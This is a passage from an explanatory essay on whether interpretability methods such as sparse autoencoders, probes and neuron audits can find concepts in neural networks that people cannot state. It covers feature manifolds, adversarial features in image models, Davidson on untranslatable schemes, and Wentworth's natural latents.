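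Language models may be less prone to this problem. They do a huge number of different things, most of them rarely, and an SAE has to cover all of them with one dictionary. The dictionary may not have room for a thousand animals, so the SAE may learn the fifty measurements instead. What an SAE finds would then depend on its size.

Evidence from real language models supports the same conclusion. Leask, Bussmann and Nanda (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of them improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it must have been missing information. They also trained an SAE on the dictionary directions of another SAE and found that these directions often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, so the larger SAE's latents were not basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking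 for basic units by other means or choosing whatever SAE size suits the task. A labelled test implicitly favours the size whose level of detail matches its labels.

### Which property belongs to which thing

Adding up parts loses information when a scene contains more than one object. The directions for red, square, blue and circle have the same sum whether the square is red and the circle blue or the other way round. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck, and surveys ways a network might tell such scenes apart.

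One possibility is to transform each part according to its role. If $x$ describes the animal on top and $y$ the one underneath, the network could store

$$r = Ax + By ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two fixed matrices. If $v$ is the direction for "duck", a duck on top contributes $Av$ and a duck underneath contributes $Bv$. In a space with many dimensions, these two directions will usually be almost at right angles, so an SAE would be expected to give each an entry of its own. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo features". A test that looked for "duck" with one SAE latent would miss every duck in the other position.

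Echo features could also make a probing test and a steering test disagree about the same direction. In a hypothetical example from the same survey, a layer transforms information about the previous word by $A$ and copies it into the current word's activation. A probe trained on the last word of toxic prompts might pick up the copied direction $Av$ and predict toxicity well. But if the model's next word depends more on the original direction $v$, removing $Av$ would have little effect.

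Both kinds of test might also miss relations that a network represents with shared tags. The network could link two words by giving them the same arbitrary tag, as a cloakroom gives a coat and its owner the same number. The tag would mean only that the two words match. An SAE latent for such a tag would fire on unrelated things in different texts, so it would get a poor description however much the network relied on it. When Wattenberg and Viégas wrote, it was an open question whether large models contain many echo features or tags, and they offered both as reasons to investigate.

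### What an SAE does to a circle

Some concepts have an order that a list of separate directions doesn't capture. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, much as small networks do with numbers in modular addition. The interpretability company Goodfire has collected many more cases. Its *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) lists smooth curves for years and for the number of characters in a line, surfaces for colours, and a complicated shape in a genomic model that represents the tree of life. Researchers call these curves and surfaces manifolds.

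A labelled test can miss that a representation is circular. If a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six. A linear probe could therefore identify each day perfectly without revealing that Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday.

An SAE with enough entries tends to cut the circle into arcs. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a simple circle. With 4, 8 or 24 SAE latents, each one fired on its own stretch of the circle, and the stretches became shorter as the dictionary grew. The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose $n$ dictionary directions are equally spaced around a circle of radius one. To reproduce a point halfway between two neighbours exactly, the SAE needs a total activity of

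$$\frac{1}{\cos(180^\circ / n)} .$$

This is 1.41 for 4 directions, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. The gain from each new entry shrinks but doesn't disappear. Michaud and colleagues found that the circle could take up dozens of entries before the loss levelled off.

Latents that an SAE uses to cover one manifold are unavailable for other features. In a simulation where adding latents to the most common feature, a manifold, kept lowering the loss, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they let the manifold's points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped adding latents to it early. If real manifolds vary in this way, few latents may be wasted.

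In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B template sentences in which one thing varied, such as the day, the temperature or a person's age. They found that the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Steering from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones changed the model's output gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

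They then trained SAEs of five designs. An ideal SAE would represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of entries, about as many as the manifold has dimensions. All five designs instead spread each manifold over many partly redundant entries, so reconstruction kept improving well past that number. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some entries for the decade and others for a particular final digit. An SAE like this would pass a test with the label "1980s". Bhalla and colleagues stress that the shape is still present in the SAE's output as a whole, but nobody could see it by looking at one entry at a time.

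Goodfire used a method that needs no labels to find a manifold of rhymes. It runs from perfect rhymes for "-ore", such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor ones such as "wire". The 23 SAE latents that reconstruct it have automatic descriptions on subjects such as words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history, and the names of parties in legal opinions. None of the descriptions mentions rhyme, though each might predict its own latent well and get a good auto-interpretability score.

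Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble the manifolds by grouping SAE latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another, after allowing for how often each fires on its own. This recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one they had not been looking for, which tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is. Comparing the directions of the dictionary entries, as earlier work had done, failed to recover the groups. They regard their method as a workaround, since many SAE latents take part in several things at once, which blurs the groups.

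The evidence for manifolds is strong, but it concerns the form of representations more than their content. In most cases, researchers started with a concept people already have, such as weekdays, and studied the shape of its representation. Even rhyme and measurement error, the two that researchers found without labels, can each be described in a short phrase.

### Strong signals and weak ones

Every method so far is more likely to find a feature that explains much of the variance in the activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that variance can be a poor guide to what a network computes. It describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions perfectly on new inputs. The answer to the easy question was a linear function of the input, and the answer to the hard one was highly nonlinear. In the layer just before the output, the easy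 answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, although the network used both in the same way.

The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first. It narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard question before the easy one. A network can also represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent, which spreads the feature's signal over more dimensions.

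An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so it inherits this preference. An SAE that dropped the hard feature could still explain 95% of the variance in that layer, above the 85% that Bhalla and colleagues required of theirs. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that are easiest to detect. They add that it would be worse if those features were also the easiest to interpret. That would be a bias towards human-like concepts that did not come from labels.

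Lampinen and colleagues accept that the difference in signal strength within the network is real, and say that the bias lies in what researchers infer from it. Ablation and steering can confirm that a feature matters, but they help only partly because researchers usually use the same variance-driven methods to choose which features to test. Ignoring variance altogether would be no better, since most of the directions in that small network were noise. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete account of the network's behaviour. In the small network, this would quickly show that the easy feature could not explain half of the answers, but no one has such an account for a language model.

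Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data while it stays encrypted. In a toy version on a 12-hour clock, each number is hidden by adding a secret 7, so 9 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 0. Someone who doesn't know the secret can add the hidden numbers and get 4. Subtracting the secret twice turns this into 2, which is five hours after nine o'clock. This toy would be easy to crack, but real schemes can carry out any algebraic calculation on data that is deliberately hard to decode. In a system built this way, a linear probe could fail at every step to find a variable that the system uses throughout.

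That proves only that such a system is possible. Nobody has suggested that ordinary training produces one. Lampinen and colleagues note that computing under encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar limits may push networks towards simpler formats.

### Do single neurons carry single concepts?

Studying neurons avoids some of these problems because researchers don't have to train a dictionary first. The 2026 neuron studies are also the best evidence that language models are tidier than the examples above suggest.

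Cammarata audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates from these preliminary audits that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata thinks most neurons that still look mixed started with a single job that then broadened. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and then to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

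Tigges and colleagues tested short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With these, a judge could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. As with the legal contracts earlier, a description can pass that test while leaving out part of what the neuron responds to. In a test that is harder to pass by accident, they switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description alone. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures of concepts, short descriptions could hardly do so well.

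Still, someone had to decide what counts as one concept, apparently using human categories. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on "what you view as 'one thing'", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one job. An automated tool reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* had unrelated jobs, but on a closer look the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. That correction seems right, but the figure could still be too high, because a person who looks hard enough for a connection can often find one. It could also be too low, because a real connection for which people have no concept would look like a mixture.

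Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. But they read each neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, which put it into words before anyone assessed whether two of those words were related. This method would be poorly suited to judging a contribution that affected the model's later processing without making any particular word more likely.

Tigges and colleagues rely less on human categories. They acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as single-purpose or mixed can depend on what counts as a concept, so they group its activity by computational role, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had only one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. This is good evidence that neurons do a small number of things, however people label them. But the descriptions are still in English, and the simulation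 left more than a quarter of the recoverable damage in place.

Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't show how a network combines its neurons. A neuron for "red" and a neuron for "red square" would each have one main concept, so the figure can't show whether the network represents colour and shape separately or together. Similarly, seven neurons could each respond to one day of the week, while the circle representing the order of the days existed only in their joint activity. Goodfire's researchers have argued both that neurons are good units of study and that manifolds should be, and these views are compatible because neurons with one main concept each can still form a manifold together.

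The number of neurons involved is also large. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure Tigges and colleagues had reported. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has many more neurons, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear description, a person would still need some other way to understand what they do together.

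The results may also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Familiar concepts seem least likely to be enough on such inputs. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90% figure. If its labellers disagree with Cammarata, the neurons may be less tidy than Cammarata thinks, or the labellers may just draw the boundaries of a concept differently.

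## Whether a model can use a distinction no person can state

A circle of weekdays is an unfamiliar way to store familiar content. Pierucci and colleagues ask about the content itself, and whether a model might use distinctions that have no counterpart in human thought. They write $M$ for everything that a model represents and uses, and $H$ for the part of it that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are the remainder:

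$$X = M \setminus H .$$

This leaves open whether $X$ contains anything. An internal structure belongs to $M$ only if it reliably tracks some regularity across contexts and affects what the model computes, so an arbitrary region of activation space doesn't qualify. It must also be more than new to belong to $X$. The idea of a mermaid, for example, combines familiar things in a new way, but anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand it. Pierucci and colleagues contrast this with the halfway point between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about themselves. If a model stores the two as vectors $z_A$ and $z_B$, the point $\tfrac12(z_A + z_B)$ exists, but it would matter only if the model's later computation depended on such in-between states in some regular way.

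Even if $H$ makes up most of $M$, a model may use distinctions that no person can state, because training favours whatever helps prediction, whether or not anyone could explain it. This is easiest to imagine for senses that people lack. For example, an electronic nose records a smell as the readings of several gas sensors over time, and a network trained on those readings may learn to tell apart smells that nobody has a word for.

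What $X$ includes depends on how "adequately" is read. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, so $H$ grows as people learn. On this reading, $X$ includes everything nobody has learned yet. Finding something in $X$ would be much less surprising than finding a distinction that nobody could ever learn.

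### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues support their case with a counting argument. They treat a property of a model's activations as the set of all states that have it, so the possible properties are the subsets of the set of states. A description is a finite string of symbols, in English, mathematics or computer code, and one can list all such strings, shortest first. But if there are infinitely many states, no list can include every property. Given any list of properties, define a new one that the first state has exactly when it lacks the first property on the list, the second state has exactly when it lacks the second, and so on. This new property differs from every property on the list, so some properties have no finite description.

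The argument is valid, but it concerns properties that no trained network could use. A network's weights are a finite list of numbers, each with a limited number of digits. Together with the network's design, they determine exactly when any neuron, or any combination of neurons, passes a given threshold. The weights and design are therefore a finite description, in code, of every distinction the network computes. Pierucci and colleagues conclude only that possible properties outnumber descriptions, and leave it to experiments to find out which properties trained models use.

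They also grant that a real network has finitely many states, so any property of those states can be described, though the description may be very long. Ten on-off neurons have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states and therefore $2^{1{,}024}$ possible properties. There are fewer than $2^{1{,}000}$ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one property in 16 million has one. For most properties, no description is much shorter than a table with a yes or no for each state. With 40 neurons, that table would have about 1.1 trillion entries.

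Here too, a network can use only a tiny and unusual selection of the possible distinctions. A neuron that takes input from 40 others has 40 weights and a threshold, so at 16 bits per number, 656 bits fully describe what it detects. By the same reasoning, any distinction used by a model with eight billion weights can be described in at most about 16 gigabytes, roughly the text of 30,000 novels. A description that long could specify a distinction too complicated for anyone to take in, though this gives no reason to think that models use such distinctions. Length is only part of the difficulty, because the single neuron's 41 numbers would fit on a page and reading them still would not reveal what it responds to.

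### Recognising what one cannot translate

An older argument in philosophy, from Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), suggests that nobody could recognise a wholly alien set of concepts. Davidson examined the idea that people might organise experience in categories so different that one could not translate between them. He equated a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A radically different scheme would then be a language that nobody could translate into ours, and Davidson asked what would make it a language at all.

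One answer is that a conceptual scheme organises the world. But organising something means arranging the things in it, so to describe how someone else organises the world, we have to use our own concepts to pick out the things they arrange. Another answer is that the scheme's sentences fit the evidence. Davidson replied that fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He thought we can't make sense of this, because our grasp of truth in another language depends on translation. To explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, we say that it is true if and only if snow is white, which already translates it.

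This does not rule out xeno-representations, because Pierucci and colleagues describe a partial failure of translation. Davidson accepted that one language may have a predicate that nothing in another language matches. He argued that such a gap makes sense against a background of successful translation, which a model that writes fluent English provides. But he also argued that when others think differently from us, no evidence can force us to say that their concepts differ and not just their beliefs. Feature absorption raised the same problem, because an SAE latent for "mammals except pigs" could be faulty or could accurately track an unfamiliar category.

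Davidson's interpreter has only a speaker's sentences and the circumstances in which the speaker accepts them. Researchers studying a network can also find a structure inside it, record when it is active and change it. Pierucci and colleagues therefore separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can identify a representation by its coordinates or by the procedure that finds it, but to interpret it they must say what distinction it encodes. They could thus have good evidence that a structure matters before anyone could state the distinction it encodes.

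This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer Davidson. A spring in a thermostat also has regular causes and effects. To show that a structure in a network represents something, researchers must show that it tracks a regularity, which is hard to do without saying what the regularity is. They could partly show this by testing whether the structure responds consistently to new examples of a kind that people can learn to recognise but not define, though people would then have learned the distinction too.

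Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate structure. First, researchers must be able to find it again across a defined set of contexts. Second, changing it must affect the model's computation or behaviour. Third, the available ways of describing it must give weak or inconsistent results while the structure stays stable. They recommend comparing the effect of changing the structure with the effects of equally large random changes. They also recommend testing each candidate on fresh data, because a search through enough structures and effects will find a striking match by chance.

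Whether a structure meets the last criterion depends on which methods are available and how hard people have tried to explain it. Small networks use waves to add numbers, and a label such as "multiple of eight" fits a wave for only some of the numbers. These waves would have met the criterion until Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network was using circles. Repeated failure to explain a structure can't prove that no explanation exists, and no general procedure can find the length of an object's shortest description. A structure could therefore meet all three criteria and still be explainable.

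### Patterns in images that people cannot see

The best-known candidate comes from image networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it, often so slightly that people see no difference. For example, a network may label an altered photo of a panda "gibbon". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks were responding to real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had treated such errors as malfunctions.

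They use "feature" more broadly than interpretability researchers do, for any quantity that one can calculate from an image. Let the correct label $y$ be $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for a dog. A feature $f$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if this remains true after the most damaging small change $\delta$ that an attacker could make:

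$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0 .$$

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In cat pictures, each number is on average 0.01 above or below its usual value, following a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses, and dog pictures have the opposite pattern. Each number also varies independently by about 0.25 for other reasons, so nobody could see the pattern. But a network can add up the differences from the usual values, using the signs in the cat pattern. The total averages $+30.7$ for cats and $-30.7$ for dogs, with a random variation of about 13.9, so the network is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.02 against the pattern reduces its accuracy to 1.3%. A list of 3,072 plus and minus signs describes this feature completely but would not help a person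 recognise a cat.

To find out whether real photos contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered each photo slightly until an ordinary trained classifier gave it a different label, then used that label in a new training set. For example, a photo of a dog, altered so that the classifier called it a cat, was labeled a cat. To a person, the labels in this set look wrong. They chose the new labels at random in one version of the set and by a fixed rule in another, such as labeling every dog a cat. They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered photos with the correct labels.

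| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The random-label result may be slightly inflated, because some visible content can become linked to the new labels. The fixed-rule result doesn't have this problem, because a network that relied on what people can see would have learned to call dogs cats and scored close to zero. Other networks can learn these patterns too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other designs on the fixed-rule set, and those that learned most from it were also the most easily fooled by adversarial images made for the original design.

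This is strong evidence that image networks can use predictive patterns that no list of labelled concepts contains. Network Dissection would give no credit for finding such a pattern, and TCAV could not find one, as Freiesleben points out. Ilyas and colleagues add that building human expectations into explanations to make them easier to understand hides some of what the network relies on. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that many more of the useful ones are non-human than human.

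It is less clear that these patterns are xeno-representations. Ilyas and colleagues altered images rather than isolating a variable inside the network. People also know what the patterns indicate, since the training labels are ordinary words such as "cat". Only the cue is unfamiliar, and perhaps only slightly. Freiesleben suggests that a network might recognise sweaters by a typical texture, while people would use shape. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with patterns people recognise, and may be more interpretable than they appear. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could see them.

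Some adversarial examples may not involve any pattern that people have missed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses in one network's weights. A network's unexpected response to an altered image therefore does not by itself show that the network has learned such a pattern.

### Attacks that look meaningful

Networks might rely less on unreadable patterns if their input were closer to what people see. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) noted that people's eyes move constantly and see an object at varying sharpness, while a classifier usually gets one still picture. They gave their classifier four versions of each image at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random noise and small changes of position, contrast and colour. They also combined the predictions of several layers, because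 when an attack changes the last layer's prediction, the middle layers often still respond to the original object.

Attacks on this classifier produced changes that people could understand. To turn a pear into an apple, the attack added an edge that divided the pear into two apples. A cloud became the snow on a mountain, and an elephant turned green and spiky, like a dinosaur. Starting from a plain grey square, the same procedure produced recognisable pictures, while with an ordinary classifier it produced noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a sign that the classifier had learned more natural representations.

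However, these attacks could change each colour value by up to 128 steps out of 255, while the usual limit is 8. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger attack within the usual limit. The classifier's accuracy on attacked images fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes. The earlier tests had given higher figures because the classifier's randomness and its way of combining layers made it hard for the attack to find the most damaging changes. Some of the successful small changes still looked meaningful but others did not, so the classifier evidently still responded to patterns that people can't read.

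Anyone who judged this network by its pictures would have been too optimistic. A picture of a dinosaur shows that the network responds to features of dinosaurs, but doesn't rule out that it also responds to things no person would notice. How human a network's features look also depends partly on how researchers search for them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained recognisable pictures even from ordinary classifiers by searching for changes at many resolutions at once, adding noise and small shifts, and attacking several classifiers together.

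### Candidates in language models

Nobody appears to have reported a real representation in a language model that meets all three criteria. The closest cases involve unfamiliar ways of expressing something that people can easily state.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes training the vector for an invented word so that Google's Gemma gave one-sentence answers when a prompt contained the word. When Gemma was asked for synonyms of the word, its list included "lack". The paper calls this a "machine-only synonym", meaning a word connected to the model's behaviour in a way people would not expect. People can still describe the behaviour itself as answering in one sentence.

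Gibberish can also carry ordinary content. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for strings that people can't read but that models treat much like normal instructions. Three models trained on instructions rewritten this way won 47 to 52% of comparisons with models trained on the originals, so they had learned about as much. The original instructions state what the unreadable versions mean.

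Some SAE latents come closer to the criterion of unstable descriptions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found many whose automatic labels did not match the inputs they fired on or the effects of steering with them. It also found no consistent way to tell from a description whether an SAE latent would behave as expected. But a poor description or a badly trained SAE could also cause these problems. An SAE latent labeled "coffee" that also fires on "coffins" may just respond to the letters the words share. The few neuron poles that Cammarata's audits could not explain might be better candidates, since researchers can always find the same neuron again.

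The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because few people have searched without a human concept in mind. Text contains faint statistical cues, such as those that reveal an author's native language. A model might combine thousands of these cues in a way nobody could state, even though its conclusion was familiar.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects alien concepts to appear mainly in theoretical work. It suggests that the features people use to recognise dogs may be the best available, though the results on adversarial images make this less plausible. In physics and mathematics, people have often replaced their own concepts with more useful ones, and a more capable system might go further. Some AI systems now do original work in these fields. Pierucci and colleagues cite the OpenAI system that in September 2026 solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a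 question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People can read the mathematics in the proof, but it doesn't show whether the models that found it used equally familiar variables internally.

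## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the conditions for translation

Davidson asked whether a set of concepts could be impossible to translate. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has studied what would guarantee a translation. Wentworth starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the physical world supplies many of the concepts people use, so other minds should find them too. If that is right, a capable model should share many human concepts, so the labels in interpretability tests are less arbitrary than they look.

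*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything about the system that matters far away from it. For example, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle. Human compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.

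Chaos is one reason to expect short summaries. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until an observer can no longer predict where in the box they are. The observer still knows the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, because those do not change.

Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. For example, every human label could be reasonable to look for in a model even if capable minds also learned many compact summaries that people had never named.

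### When one agent's concepts must appear in another's

Wentworth treated abstractability and human compatibility as empirical questions and hoped to prove theorems about convergence. The clearest result so far is in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), which starts from the old philosophical problem that two theories can make exactly the same predictions while using completely different unobserved quantities.

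Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, both observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each uses a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in their own model of the world, to explain how the parts are related. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts if they are independent once its value is fixed:

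$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) .$$

The unknown bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls. The first set helps predict the second only by giving information about the bias.

A latent variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if either part is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) .$$

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across patches of a photo of it, because any patch shows the colour. But the colour would not usually mediate between the patches, because they may also share other features, such as the lighting.

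A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. If two chunks of the gas are far apart and each contains many molecules, either one gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the detailed motion in one chunk reveals almost nothing about the motion in the other, so temperature also mediates.

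The central theorem is that a mediator $\Lambda$ determines any redundant variable $\Lambda'$. Once $\Lambda$ is fixed, the two parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so a reading of $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ is independent of a reading from $X_2$. If $\Lambda'$ still had a 90% chance of one value and a 10% chance of another, the two readings would disagree $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time. But redundancy means that they always agree, so $\Lambda'$ can have only one value for each value of $\Lambda$.

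It follows that if Alice uses a natural latent and Bob's latent variable mediates between the same parts, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. If Bob's is also natural, each is a function of the other.

No weaker condition gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, since fixing $X_1$ leaves nothing about it for $X_2$ to predict, or he might use $X_2$ for the same reason. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent variable must be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, which is the definition of redundancy. The theorem already assumes that her latent variable mediates, so it must be natural. Without that assumption, a constant would qualify, because a constant is a function of any variable.

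The hidden Markov processes in Shai and colleagues' experiment show what can happen without a natural latent. Let $X_1$ be the tokens so far and $X_2$ the tokens still to come. The hidden state mediates between them, and so does an ideal observer's belief about the state. In the earlier example, an observer who had seen "ab" gave state B a probability of only 52%, so the belief does not determine the state. The state does not determine the belief either, because the process can be in B after many different sequences. One agent could therefore think in states and another in beliefs, and both could make the same predictions even though neither latent variable is a function of the other.

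### Two batches of coin flips

Real concepts seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Write $H(A \mid B)$ for the average uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $B$. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure how far the parts are from being independent given $\Lambda$, and let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that either part leaves. Then

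$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}} .$$

The worked example is a coin whose bias $\Lambda$ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times to get a first batch, $X_1$, and another 1,000 times to get a second, $X_2$. She notes the median of each batch, which is whichever of heads and tails came up more often. $\Lambda'$ is the median of the first batch.

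The flips are independent once the bias is fixed, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}} = 0$. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same median, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. Since only one batch contributes any error, a more careful count lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

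Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A coin with a bias of 0.7 is almost certain to give more heads than tails in 1,000 flips, while one with a bias of 0.51 does so only about 73% of the time. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the uncertain region, from about 0.47 to 0.53, covers 6% of the possible biases. In that region the median carries up to one bit of information, which gives about 0.06 bits on average over all possible biases.

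The median does not determine the bias in return, since a median of heads fits biases of both 0.6 and 0.9. The median also isn't a natural latent, because even if Carol knows that both medians are heads, seeing 900 heads in the first batch should make her expect about 900 in the second.

The bias itself comes closer to being natural, but no finite batch reveals its exact value. In earlier work, Wentworth and Lorell used a looser "stochastic" definition that handles such cases, requiring only that the two parts support nearly the same estimate of the latent variable, even if that estimate is uncertain. The stricter definition gives cleaner guarantees, so they wanted to show that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one does too. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, then found an invalid step they could not fix.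 About a year later they announced a new proof.

### What the agents have to share

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to everything that might happen in $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they may disagree about other things they observe. They must also divide their observations into the same two parts, and each agent's latent variable must account for all the dependence between the parts. Condensation, a rival theory, also needs some initial agreement. According to *condensation and relevance*, the agents must share a few "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments, before the theory can show that they share more abstract concepts.

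It is not obvious what should count as a neural network's latent variable. One candidate is everything the network has stored after reading the first half of a document. This satisfies the last assumption, because the network's predictions about the second half depend on the first half only through what it has stored. But it also makes the theorem almost trivial. If the network has stored enough to reconstruct the first half word for word, then anything a reader could learn from the first half is a function of what the network has stored, even if the network has no feature for it.

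The theorem is more informative about a network that has to compress its input. Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains at least the same information. They therefore expect that systems with limited capacity will represent natural latents. They also show that a natural latent contains everything that is redundant across the parts, so tracking the latent should be useful to a system that has to cope with missing or unreliable inputs. Both arguments are plausible, but they are informal predictions about what training favours, which the theorem does not prove.

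### A model that predicts better than people do

People and a more capable model won't assign the same probabilities to everything, so the full result often won't apply. Part of it still holds, because the argument that a mediator determines anything redundant uses only one set of probabilities, which can be the model's. If the model's latent variables account for all the dependence under its probabilities, and a human concept is still redundant under the same probabilities, then the concept is a function of those latent variables.

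Suppose a model detects that two chunks of gas share a temperature and also a slow current that people had never noticed. Its latent variables must account for the current, and they must also determine the temperature as long as each chunk alone still reveals it. But the temperature does not determine the current, so there is no guarantee that the current can be translated into human terms. A better predictor would thus keep the human concepts that remain redundant and could add any number of others.

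Better prediction can also show that a concept was never redundant. If the container is losing heat on one side, the two chunks have different temperatures, so one cannot read "the temperature of the gas" from either.

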